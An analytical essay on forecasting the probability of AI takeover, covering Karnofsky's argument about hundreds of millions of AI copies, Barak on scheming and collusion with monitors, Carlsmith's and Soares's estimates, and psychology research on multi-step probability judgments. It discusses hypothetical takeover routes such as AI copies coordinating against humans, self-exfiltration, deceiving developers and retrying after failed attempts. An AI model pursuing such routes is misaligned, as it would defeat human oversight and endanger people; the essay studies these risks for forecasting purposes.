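Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in his influential Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems wouldn't need Bostrom's cognitive superpowers to defeat humanity. Systems with roughly human abilities could do it if there were enough of them.

Karnofsky assumes that the first AI able to do any job a person can do remotely arrives around 2036, and that training it takes far more computing power than running it. On these assumptions, its developer could then use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and perhaps 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to pay for more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware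 they had. Karnofsky compares them to an equally large population of skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks people would be right to worry about such a population, even if it included no geniuses.

The argument makes a good case that superintelligence isn't required, but it depends heavily on the AI systems coordinating. Karnofsky starts by supposing that they are working together to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they would win. A hundred million copies that served different customers and reported one another's misconduct would not act as a single force. He considers the objection that companies and governments with their own AI systems would keep each other in check, and answers that this wouldn't help if the systems had different goals from humans and were willing to cooperate against them. That is true, but the main uncertainty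 is whether they would be willing.

Barak offers some evidence that current models generally don't scheme. In his view, when they misbehave, their behavior is still related to the task. A model might satisfy the letter of an instruction and ignore its purpose, but it generally doesn't pretend to work on the task while pursuing a goal of its own. He therefore expects that a model doing a job won't collude with another model monitoring it. If he is right, running more copies doesn't help AI systems take over, and some of the copies can guard the others. Barak doesn't rule out that more capable models will scheme, and he says testing for this will get harder as models better understand their situation.

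Greater numbers also cannot fully make up for a lack of ability. Carlsmith notes that a system could outperform the best individual workers and still lose to the best human organisations, which would have their own AI tools. Some research has to wait for physical experiments, however many researchers are available.

Karnofsky's pathway thus replaces one demanding requirement with another, as alternatives often do. An AI that pays people instead of persuading them needs money, and one that relies on robots needs the robots to exist. A forecaster who adds an alternative to her estimate should account for whatever else it requires when she assigns it a probability.

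### How much alternatives add

Suppose the forecaster now thinks that there are two independent ways to perform each of her four steps, and that each way has a 50% chance of working. A step fails only if both ways fail, which happens 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. Each step therefore succeeds 75% of the time, and the chance that all four succeed is

0.75<sup>4</sup> = 0.316, or 31.6%.

Of her 1,600 equally likely futures, 1,200 now get past the first step, 900 past the second, 675 past the third and about 506 past the fourth, compared with 100 past the fourth in her original estimate.

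Suppose there is only one way to get each capability, but an AI could take over with any three of the four. There are 16 equally likely combinations of capabilities, including the one where it has none. The AI has all four in one combination and exactly three in four others, so it can take over in 5 out of 16, or 31.3%. Letting the AI do without any one of the four raises the probability of takeover almost as much as adding a second way to get each of them.

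The chance of a takeover also depends on whether an AI can mix steps from different plans. Suppose it has two four-step plans with no steps in common, and each step has a 50% chance of success. Each plan then has a 6.25% chance of working, and the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9375<sup>2</sup>, or 12.1%. If the steps are interchangeable, the AI can use either plan's version of each step, which gives it 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible plans, and only one of them has to work.

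| What the AI needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| All four capabilities, with one way to get each | 6.25% |
| Either of two separate four-step plans | 12.1% |
| Any three of the four capabilities | 31.3% |
| All four capabilities, with two interchangeable ways to get each | 31.6% |

The last two figures are about five times the original, and the common cause in the previous section's example also raised the estimate about fivefold. The forecaster can't apply both increases in full, because multiplying 6.25% by five twice gives more than 150%. If one factor makes the AI good at everything, the AI will often succeed with its first method and not need a second.

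### Choosing the best available pathway

The 31.6% figure assumes that the AI ends up using whichever method works. If it had to choose one method for each step in advance, without knowing which would work, each of the four steps would have a 50% chance of success, and its overall chance would again be 6.25%. To benefit from alternatives, it must either predict which will succeed or be able to try another after a failure.

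Trying again is risky, because a failed attempt may alert people. Suppose the AI can't predict which method will work, and half of failed attempts lead people to shut it down. It completes a step if its first method works (50%), or if the first method fails, nobody stops it, and the second works (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%). Each step then has a 62.5% chance of success, and the chance of completing all four is 15.3%. The same list of alternatives therefore helps an AI much more if it can predict which method will work, or if nobody is watching it.

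In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith models an AI's decision as a comparison between its best option for seeking power and its best option for behaving. A forecaster who carefully assesses one story, such as an AI escaping from a lab, may therefore be assessing a plan that the AI would never choose. The AI's alternative plans also affect how much a defence achieves. If its best plan has a 30% chance of success and its second-best has a 25% chance, blocking the best one lowers its chance by only five percentage points, compared with 30 if it had no other plan.

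An AI may not be free to wait for its best opportunity. Sotala considers two AI systems that could each take over if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so each might attempt a takeover early despite poor odds. In Sotala's scenario "The wars of the desperate AIs", several systems do this and cause catastrophic damage before people contain them. Such competition could lead to more takeover attempts, each less likely to succeed.

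### Steps that every pathway shares

Some steps, such as having a motive, have no alternative. The forecaster assumed that an AI with all four capabilities would be motivated to use them. Suppose instead there is only a 20% chance that any sufficiently capable AI will seek power. With two ways to perform each of the other steps, the probability of takeover is then 0.2 × 31.6% = 6.3%, almost exactly her original answer.

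More alternatives would raise the 31.6%, but they could never raise the total above 20%. In general,

P(takeover) = P(shared step) × P(at least one pathway succeeds, given the shared step).

The second factor can't be greater than 1, so the total can't exceed the probability of the shared step. Someone who doubts that takeover is likely can therefore make a good case by showing that every story about how it might happen depends on the same improbable step, without refuting each one.

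It is hard to find an improbable step that every pathway to takeover requires. None of the forecaster's four capabilities clearly qualifies, since each has possible substitutes. The pathways share only broader conditions. The AI needs something to run on and some tendency to seek or hold power, and people must fail to stop it while they still can. It's harder to be confident that conditions this broad won't be met.

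A step that only some routes to takeover require is easily mistaken for one that they all require. For example, an AI might deceive its developers into deploying it, but developers might also deploy a dangerous AI without being deceived. Sotala's reasons for releasing one include competition and misplaced confidence that it is safe. A 20% chance of deployment through deception therefore doesn't limit the risk of takeover to 20%. If these other reasons raise the overall chance of deploying a dangerous AI to 50%, the limit is 50%.

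### How listing routes can inflate an estimate

Some researchers think that takeover, or something worse, is likely because it could happen in so many ways. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* argues that an AI able to do science would have several advantages over humans, such as speed, mathematical ability and the option of running on more hardware, and that any one of these would be enough for it to outperform them. It also argues that AI would stay near human level for long only if many things went a particular way. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares writes that most possible outcomes are ruinous and that avoiding ruin requires following a narrow course. He put the chance of ruin within current lifetimes above 90%.

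These arguments usefully correct the view that takeover depends on a single sequence of events in which every detail must be right. But the number of routes doesn't determine the probability that one of them will work. Speed and the option of running on more hardware, for instance, both depend on having enough computing power, so a shortage would reduce both. An AI could also outperform humans at science without taking power from them.

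Suppose that a forecaster lists ten routes to takeover and gives each a 10% chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> = 0.65, or 65%.

Suppose any one of ten capabilities would be enough, and each has a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 10% if they all succeed or fail together, and 100% if no two can work in the same future. The ten separate probabilities are compatible with any figure from 10% to 100%.

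The truth is probably between the extremes. Suppose the routes work only if the world's defences are poor, which has a 20% chance, and each route then has a 50% chance of working. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now just under 20%, because they all fail in the other 80% of futures. Adding a hundred more such routes would make almost no difference.

A forecaster who multiplies the original failure rates of alternative routes to takeover overstates the risk. Under the chain rule, each route's chance of failing should assume that the earlier routes have already failed. If an AI has failed to steal money, deceive its monitors and recruit supporters, people are probably well prepared, and its next idea is less promising than it looked at the start. The same mistake makes estimates too low when a forecaster multiplies the success rates of capabilities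 that are all required.

The length of the list also depends on how finely the forecaster divides the routes. "Get money by crime" could be one route, or separate entries for fraud, theft and extortion. If she gives each new entry the probability she had given to the whole, the total rises without any new reason for concern. This mistake is especially likely with small probabilities, since few people can tell a 2% route from a 0.2% one.

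Sotala's summary distinguishes two levels of strategic advantage, four main sources of dangerous capability, three ways for an AI to become autonomous, and either one AI or several. These combine into 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 48 routes, before counting the finer options. Half of the routes share each level of advantage and a third share each way of becoming autonomous, so it would make little sense to calculate the total risk as if the routes were independent. Doing so with a 2% chance for each route would produce a 62% risk. Sotala does no such calculation.

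Some of the combinations also lead to different outcomes. Sotala's lower level of strategic advantage is enough to cause a global catastrophe with at least ten million deaths, but not necessarily enough to dominate the world. The desperate AI systems reach that level and still lose. Their failed attempts might weaken governments and so help a later AI succeed, but a forecaster shouldn't count them as takeovers.

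### Do alternatives get around Carlsmith's premises?

Soares thought estimates like Carlsmith's should take more account of alternative routes. Carlsmith replied that his six premises leave out few of them. Advanced AI has to be possible before it can seek power, and nearly every story of catastrophe involves great damage followed by humanity losing control. The main stories also involve strong incentives to build the systems and serious difficulty in aligning them. He could think of exceptions, such as cases where alignment is easy but people still get it wrong, but he didn't think they made up close to half of the risk. This is consistent with the one or two percentage points he had added to his 5% for catastrophes outside the premises, which would be roughly 17–29% of the new total.

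Carlsmith's reply is convincing for most of the premises, because they describe results, not how AI systems achieve them. Humanity is disempowered whether AI systems use theft, persuasion or robots, so a new route makes the disempowerment premise more probable but doesn't bypass it. The premises about incentives and alignment are easier to bypass, since they describe why people would deploy dangerous systems, and people might do so for other reasons. The reply also means that the 40% Carlsmith gave to disempowerment has to cover every route to that outcome, and a forecaster who pictures only one or two will make the estimate too low.

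Sotala's four scenarios provide a rough test of Carlsmith's six premises, and none is a clear case of takeover that the premises exclude. The classic story of a superintelligent AI that escapes is compatible with all six. So is the story of Google's adviser, provided that the AI is really in charge and not the managers. The desperate AI systems don't satisfy the disempowerment premise, but they don't take over either. In the fourth scenario, people gradually hand their decisions to AI because it is profitable. The premises can still hold if the systems eventually seize power that nobody meant to give them. If the systems never do this, the scenario is gradual disempowerment and not takeover.

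The same scenarios are a serious problem for finer lists of capabilities. Google's adviser gains power without self-exfiltration and without other AI systems to coordinate with, so two of the forecaster's four requirements are unnecessary. Carlsmith's defence doesn't cover such requirements, because they name particular methods. The forecaster could repair her list by replacing each method with what it achieves, so that "self-exfiltration" becomes "becoming safe from shutdown by any means". That is much more plausible as a requirement, but its probability depends on what companies, governments and thieves do as well as on the AI, and a test of whether a model can copy itself would cover only part of the requirement.

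## How the number and framing of steps change the answer

A forecaster who gives each of four required capabilities a 50% chance gets an estimate of 6.25%. If she thinks of a fifth requirement and gives it 50% too, her estimate falls to about 3.1%, even though she has learned nothing about AI. Someone who divides the same event into two requirements at 50% each gets 25%. These estimates differ because of how people choose the probabilities. If the probabilities were correct, the number of steps would make no difference, because splitting a step in two does not change the chance that the whole step happens.

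### Moderate uncertainty about every step

Soares argued in his review of Carlsmith's report that people try to look reasonably uncertain about each step, so their answers stay fairly close to 50%. The product of n such answers then tends towards 1 in 2<sup>n</sup>, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the format of the argument.

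The blogger Zack Davis gives a more extreme example. Suppose the correct probability of some claim is 90%. Someone who wants to make it look doubtful divides it into 24 parts that must all be true, and a cautious listener gives each part 95%. The product is 29%. To reach 90%, the listener would have to give each part about 99.6%, so small differences near 100% greatly change the product.

| Probability given to each of 24 parts | Product |
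|---|---|
| 95% | 29% |
| 97% | 48% |
| 99% | 79% |
| 99.6% | 91% |

A correct chain of probabilities may include many extreme values, even though they sound arrogant. Suppose a jar holds 100 sweets of a single colour, which is equally likely to be red, green or blue. The chance that all 100 are blue is one in three. Broken into steps, the first sweet has a one in three chance of being blue, and each of the other 99 has a 100% chance if all the ones before it are blue. A forecaster who, as a rule, never went above 99% for any step would get 12% instead of one in three.

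Soares proposes a test of whether a forecaster has properly assumed that the earlier steps happened. If so, dividing the later steps more finely should not lower the total any further. When he tried this on himself, his answers to Carlsmith's three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He predicted a lower total from the six-premise version, and his answers of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% multiply to 69%. But he was rounding to the nearest 5%, which could explain the whole difference, because the unrounded answers behind the 69% could multiply to anything from about 59% to 77%.

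Carlsmith's typical answer was about 61% per step with six premises and about 36% with three, so he was not simply answering near 50% each time. But he was trying to keep the two totals consistent, so Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% is better evidence that people can use six premises without ending up near 1.6%, the total if each premise gets 50%.

A pull towards 50% can make an estimate too high as well as too low. If six steps each have a 90% chance, the product is 53%. A forecaster who moves every answer a quarter of the way to 50% will say 80% each time and get 26%, about half the correct figure. If each step has a 20% chance, the same forecaster will say 27.5%, and the product will be about seven times too high. Soares's argument therefore implies that long chains understate the risk only if most of the steps are likely once the earlier ones have happened. He thinks they are, but that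 is a judgment about AI that doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

### When survival is what needs many steps

Carlsmith had tried to guard against framing effects by restating his argument in terms of things going well. Soares replied that this did not help. In the restated version, humanity still avoids catastrophe if any one of the premises is false, so moderate uncertainty about six of them pushes the chance of survival towards 63 in 64, just as in the original calculation. Carlsmith said he had meant the restatement for a different problem, which is that people feel it is virtuous to be sceptical and so give low probabilities to whatever claims they are shown.

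Reversing the framing means listing the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. Soares illustrates this with three requirements, including enough time and a competent research community. He gives them probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival, though he stressed that these were not his real numbers. Assigning cautious probabilities to each step can support almost any conclusion, depending on which outcome is broken into requirements.

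| Steps at 50% each | Risk if catastrophe needs all of them | Risk if survival needs all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Soares advises writing both lists and reconciling them. A forecaster who gets a 12.5% risk from one and 77.5% from the other has contradicted herself and must change at least one of her numbers.

Some arguments do have many independent parts, as Carlsmith points out, so a forecaster cannot fix the problem by always preferring short lists. The forecaster has to judge how many separate claims the argument contains. Carlsmith thinks the argument for AI catastrophe needs at least about three, so it is hard to say his short version is padded.

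He also replied that survival may not need every item on Soares's list. Humanity might survive even if AI arrives soon, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the alignment problem. Suppose humanity certainly survives if all three things go right, and has a 30% chance if any of them goes wrong. The chance of survival is then 22.5% plus 30% of the remaining 77.5%, or about 46%, which is about twice the figure in the illustration.

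Eli Lifland, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, made a related complaint in his own review. Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether one or more AI systems will disempower humanity. Lifland would instead ask how likely humanity is to reach a position in which nobody will deploy a system that could do so. He compares this to a strategy board game, where good players aim for positions they can expect to win from. The choice of question matters most when many groups can build dangerous AI. If 20 developers each had an independent 95% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all 20 avoided it would be 36%. A very high probability of disaster might then be correct, even though it feels overconfident.

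Lifland's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 30%, and he put the risk of any existential catastrophe caused by AI at 35–40%. Carlsmith replied that forecasting a good future would involve many issues outside his report, such as people misusing well-behaved AI. He agreed that it is important to reach a state where nobody deploys dangerous AI systems, and said he could perhaps have stressed this more.

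In his 2022 essay on why he expects ruin, Soares himself lists many things that must go right, and he anticipates the charge that he has made the multiple-stage mistake in reverse. He concedes that the items are correlated, and that some can stand in for others, since a good enough technical solution might make global coordination unnecessary. He also concedes that naming more problems cannot lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. For example, if there is a 20% chance that humanity is competent, and a competent humanity solves each of six problems with 90% probability, the chance of survival is at least about 11%, even if an incompetent humanity would never survive. Treating the six problems as independent coin tosses would instead give 1.6%.

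Soares's figure of over 90% therefore depends mostly on one judgment, that the world will handle AI about as badly as he thinks it handled COVID-19, and not on multiplying a long list. A commenter on the essay pointed out that he had also left out the premise that an early rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity. Leaving it out amounts to treating it as close to certain. Every item on his list could go wrong without a takeover if the AI were not capable enough to win, so a list of conditions for survival can omit the question of capability just as easily as a list of conditions for catastrophe can omit alternative routes.

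Davis's 24-part example comes from a dialogue in which a sceptic uses it against a pessimist. The pessimist says that perhaps two dozen things will change between the time when people can still correct AI systems and the time when they can't, and that nobody gets two dozen things right on the first try. The sceptic answers that the same argument could have "proved" that AI would never make pictures people like. A model has to learn what hands look like, what birds look like and which colours go together, and it might fail at any of these. Image generators learned them all, because the problems were not independent. That is a fair point about correlation, but it doesn't settle the pessimist's worry about first attempts, because when early image generators produced very strange pictures, their developers could look at the results and try again.

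### What people leave out, and equal shares

Psychologists have studied how a question's layout affects probability estimates since long before anyone made such estimates about AI. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they published in 1978. They showed college students a fault tree, a diagram of the possible causes of an unwanted event, for a car that fails to start. The full version had six categories, such as battery and fuel system, plus "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged in each category, and those who saw the full tree put about 8 in "all other problems".

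Other groups saw trees with three of the six categories missing. They should have added the missing categories' whole share to "other", but added only a small part of it. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did little better.

| Who saw which tree | "Other", allowing for the omissions | "Other", as estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Students, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
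| Students, without battery, fuel and engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought cars failed to start less often. Splitting one category into two made people attribute about 30% more failures to it, while adding detail within a category made little difference.

A forecaster who works through one chain of premises is in much the same position as the students with the pruned trees, because she has a detailed picture of one way the outcome could happen and a vague sense of others. These results are a reason to distrust small allowances for "everything else", including the one or two percentage points Carlsmith added for catastrophes outside his premises, although he argued separately that little was missing. The results do not directly test chains, in which every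 premise must hold, because a car needs only one fault to fail and the students were dividing up a fixed total.

*Support Theory*, by Tversky and Koehler (1994), explains this kind of result more generally. In their account, people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Listing specific forms an event could take raises its judged probability, and listing specific alternatives to it lowers it. "Takeover by hacking, persuasion, weapons or any other means" should therefore get a higher estimate than "takeover", and a question that first names five ways of preventing takeover should get a lower one. Listing the ways something could happen and listing the steps it requires thus tend to push estimates in opposite directions, though both are called breaking a problem down.

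The finding most relevant to Soares's argument comes from five studies in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005). Fox and Clemen propose that people start by giving equal probability to every option presented to them, then adjust too little for what they know. For example, people would start at one half if asked whether Sunday will be the hottest day of next week, but would start Sunday at one in seven if asked which day will be hottest. People who knew more about the subject were less biased towards equal probabilities, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed the bias.

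Every premise in a chain is a yes-or-no question, so a forecaster who starts by giving each answer an equal share starts at 50% for each premise and 1.6% for a chain of six. Soares gave no psychological mechanism for his 1 in 2<sup>n</sup>, and this provides one. But a forecaster who asks directly whether AI will take over also starts at 50%, and if she adjusts too little, her estimate will be too high whenever the correct answer is below 50%. The gap between a chain and a direct estimate could therefore come from an error in either.

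Asking people for a range instead of a single probability may not remove the bias. In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people who gave a lower and an upper probability were still affected by the number of options. Careful conditional wording does not make people immune either. In *Partition-Edit-Count*, the psychologist Craig Fox and a colleague found that answers to conditional probability problems shifted with small changes in wording and with how events were grouped.

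### Evidence that people overrate conjunctions

A large body of research also seems to point the other way. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between gambles, some of which depended on a single event and some on a series of events. People's sense of how likely a series was stayed too close to the probability of its individual events, so they overestimated the chance that all of them would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. For example, seven independent events that each have a 90% chance seem likely to all happen, but they do so only 48% of the time, while at least one of seven independent events with a 10% chance each happens 52% of the time.

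Stories make the error worse. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a 1982 survey that asked 245 students about disasters in the coming year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average answer was 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000, and their average was 3.1%. Every such earthquake flood is also a North American flood, so the second event cannot be more likely than the first.

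Tversky and Kahneman then put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave a 0.47% chance to a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a break, which is more than three times as high even though both events would have to happen. They suggest that the invasion gives people a cause for the break. People naturally ask how likely the break would be if there were an invasion, and their answer raises their estimate of both happening.

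People also make this error when there is no story. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, had 29 students learn the contents of five boxes by watching a computer draw marbles from them. The students then estimated the chance of drawing particular marbles from two boxes at once. Their estimates were 17 or 18 percentage points too high on average. About half broke the rule that two events cannot be more likely together than either is alone, and more practice with the boxes did not help. Most students seemed to take an average weighted towards the lower probability. For events at 50% and 80%, an average with four-fifths of the weight on the lower figure gives 56%, while multiplying gives 40%.

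In a second experiment, people overestimated less when memory aids showed them the separate probabilities, and multiplication described their judgments better. This result is the most useful for comparing the two kinds of estimate because it suggests that people overestimate the probability of a conjunction largely when they have to combine the separate probabilities in their heads.

### Chains and vivid stories

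A forecaster who multiplies explicit probabilities doesn't have to combine them by intuition, so the errors in Bar-Hillel's and Nilsson's experiments should mostly disappear. Her inputs can still be wrong because she avoids extreme probabilities, updates too little on earlier steps, or neglects routes that the chain omits. Updating too little and neglecting routes usually make the estimate too low. Avoiding extreme probabilities may not lower the estimate if some steps are unlikely, but it does if each step is likely given the earlier ones. The estimate for a long chain of such steps should therefore usually be too low.

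Someone who judges a vivid story as a whole is more likely to overestimate its probability. The story of Sable's escape from the lab, for example, gives a cause for each event, so a reader may find the full sequence more believable than some of its parts. The same reader may underestimate the probability of takeover in general, because it could happen in many ways that are each unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman warn that forecasting from scenarios favours a chain of likely steps over an equally probable outcome that can come about by many unlikely routes. In *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, Carlson and Yates found that people often rate "A or B" as less likely than one of the two alone.

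None of these experiments was about AI, and the size of the errors varies too much to apply to AI risk estimates. Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, note that people overrate some conjunctions at least 80% of the time and others hardly ever. Multiplying Carlsmith's 5% by a standard correction would therefore be a mistake.

A pull towards 50% could have had only a small effect on that 5%. Suppose each of Carlsmith's six answers had moved a tenth of the way from his real view to 50%. Undoing this would raise his answers of 65%, 80% and 95% but lower his two answers of 40%, on alignment difficulty and disempowerment, so the product would rise only from 5.1% to 5.6%. A pull towards 50% cannot turn a belief that something is likely into an answer of 40%. If those two answers are far too low, either Carlsmith did not update enough on the earlier premises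 or he is wrong about AI.

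## What forecasting studies show about multi-step estimates

The psychological experiments explain how a long chain of premises could produce an estimate that is too low, but they don't show that forecasters who multiply steps do worse than those who judge the outcome directly. Testing that requires comparing both kinds of estimate with the right answer. Researchers have done this mostly for quantities, such as the amount of tobacco a country grows, and much less for the probability of an event.

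### Estimating a quantity in parts

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 business students to estimate up to five quantities. About half answered directly. The others answered a series of smaller questions, and the researchers combined their answers. One problem asked how many postcards Philadelphia high schools sent to a radio station in a contest to win a rock concert. Students given the smaller questions estimated the area's population, the percentage in high school, the percentage of those students who took part, and the number of cards each participant wrote.

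The researchers measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true figure by the smaller. If the true figure is 10, estimates of 2 and 50 are both off by a factor of five. Decomposed estimates were significantly better than direct ones in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in only one, by a tiny margin. On the tobacco question, 64% of direct estimates were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of decomposed ones. The gains were largest on the questions that students knew least about, although even decomposed estimates were typically off by a factor of more than 100 on the postcard question.

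In a later experiment, MacGregor and Armstrong (*Judgmental Decomposition*, 1994) asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities. Decomposition improved estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, but made them worse for three of the four smaller ones.

| Quantity | Typical error factor, direct | Typical error factor, decomposed |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in the US per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
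| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine TV Guide | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| US bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |

MacGregor and Armstrong had expected this pattern, because people have little sense of very large numbers but may know something about the parts. The immigration question did not meet that condition, because people disagreed about each part as much as about the total. Their errors in the parts were also not independent, and multiplication makes such errors worse. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, and if both are 20% too low, it is 36% too low.

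MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends decomposition only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. It also recommends breaking up the same problem in several ways and combining the results. Carlsmith did a little of this when he rewrote his six premises as three.

An error factor treats overestimates and underestimates alike, so these results don't show whether decomposed estimates tend to be low. *Divide and conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) did examine the direction of the errors. Participants estimated quantities from an almanac, giving a range of values with probabilities attached. Some estimated the quantity directly, some used parts that the researchers had chosen, and some chose their own parts. Neither kind of decomposition made a significant difference to accuracy or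 to calibration, which is how well people's stated probabilities match how often they turn out to be right. But direct estimates tended to be too low, while decomposed estimates tended to be too high.

This experiment is only weak evidence against critics of multi-step risk estimates, although they would predict the opposite result. A student who overestimates the number of postcards per participant can raise the total by any amount, but a probability cannot exceed 100%, so adding a step to a chain of probabilities can only lower the total or leave it unchanged.

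### Estimating the probability of an event

Experiments on probabilities come closer to the problem of takeover. Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher ran two of them for *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), in which graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions. For some of their answers, the students considered a related event and judged how likely the main claim was with and without it. The formula for combining such answers is

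P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B).

Suppose there is a 40% chance of snow, and a flight has a 70% chance of being late if it snows and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The chance of a late flight is then 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%. Students' probabilities were more accurate when they worked this way than when they answered directly, and changed less when they took the questionnaire again. Kleinmuntz and his colleagues think the calculation helps because it reduces random errors and makes people's answers less extreme.

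In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (1988), Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer had already derived an expression for the random error in a decomposed estimate, based on the characteristics of the judgments that go into it. An analyst could use it to compare that error with the error in a direct estimate. In the flight example, if snow is known to be 50% likely and each of the two conditional answers has an independent random error of about 10 percentage points, the error in the combined answer is only about 7 points, because the two errors often partly cancel.

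These results support a different calculation from Carlsmith's. The students added up two branches, one where the related event happens and one where it doesn't. Multiplying a chain of premises keeps only the first branch. For the flight, that would give 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% and leave out the 12% chance that the flight is late in clear weather. Multiplying also makes random errors larger relative to the estimate. Two answers of 50%, each with an error of about 10 points, multiply to 25% with an error of about 7 points, so the error grows from a fifth of the estimate to more than a quarter.

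Direct estimates have errors too, as the experiments on conjunctions showed. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) found that people also overestimated the chance that three spinners, like those in board games, would all stop in the black. The true chance was 12.5%, 1.6% or 0.2%, depending on the set. Even people who never rated all three as likelier than the least likely one overestimated the smallest probabilities. Many people still misunderstood the problem when Fischhoff described it as a lottery or as a leaking waste dump, where chemicals had to escape, reach someone and make that person ill. The steps to an AI takeover differ from spinners because their probabilities can't be seen directly and one step affects the next.

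None of these experiments had people multiply conditional probabilities for a real future event and then checked whether it happened. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a review on the EA Forum, found very little evidence that this method improves yes-or-no forecasts. A reader pointed out that the evidence against the method was just as weak. Much of the research the review quotes is about forecasting a series of figures, such as monthly sales. Splitting these into a trend, a seasonal pattern and random variation often helped. But the same research includes a warning that decomposition can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if making so many judgments tires the forecaster.

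The first danger is serious for estimates of takeover. For Carlsmith's fifth premise, forecasters must estimate how likely AI systems are to disempower humanity if they have already done more than a trillion dollars of damage. MacGregor says to use the method only when people have better intuitions about the parts than about the whole. It is hard to say that anyone has better intuitions about this part than about takeover in general.

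### Silver's six stages

A well-known failure of a multi-step forecast comes from US politics. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, editor of the website FiveThirtyEight, published "Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom", which listed six things Trump had to do to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave each about a 50% chance. Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chances at 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

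By the time Yudkowsky wrote about the forecast, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures for the remaining two implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, while prediction markets put the chance at 74%. Yudkowsky suggested that the market estimate corresponded to roughly a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and then an 80% chance of winning at the convention. He said that anyone who had proposed those numbers without market prices to support them would have sounded overconfident.

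Yudkowsky finds three faults in multi-step estimates and thinks Silver's forecast shows two of them. Silver probably judged the later stages by picturing Trump as he was in August 2015, when he should have pictured a candidate who had already won a string of primaries. He also gave every stage a probability in the middle of the range. The third fault, ignoring other ways to reach the outcome, does not seem to have mattered much, since a candidate can hardly win the nomination without winning delegates.

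Morris (2016) reports in Fortune that Silver still gave Trump only a 12 or 13% chance in early January 2016. In May, Silver published a post-mortem that gave a different explanation. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he admitted "We didn't just get unlucky" and said his main mistake was not basing the early forecasts on a statistical model. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, quotes him as saying he had "acted like a pundit". Wang, who also forecasts elections, agreed and thought the data had long pointed towards Trump.

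If this is right, Silver may have used the six stages to present a low opinion of Trump that he already held. Someone with the same opinion who had never heard of the stages might also have said 2%. Telling the two explanations apart would require a direct estimate that Silver made before he drew up his list.

Silver concluded in the post-mortem that 10–12% would have been a reasonable starting probability. Six stages at about 70% each would have produced that figure, whereas 50% each gave 2%, so the error he admitted amounts to about 20 percentage points per stage. Few readers in 2015 would have objected to either 50% or 70% for any one stage. Trump's victory would have been a surprise even at 10–12%, so the outcome alone does not show how far off the 2% estimate was.

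### Ten steps to transformative AI by 2043

In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, entered an Open Philanthropy essay contest with an estimate of how likely transformative AGI was to exist by 2043. They defined this as AI able to do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of a human, with a limit of $25 an hour. They broke the estimate into ten steps and gave each one a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened.

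| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They invent a way for it to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
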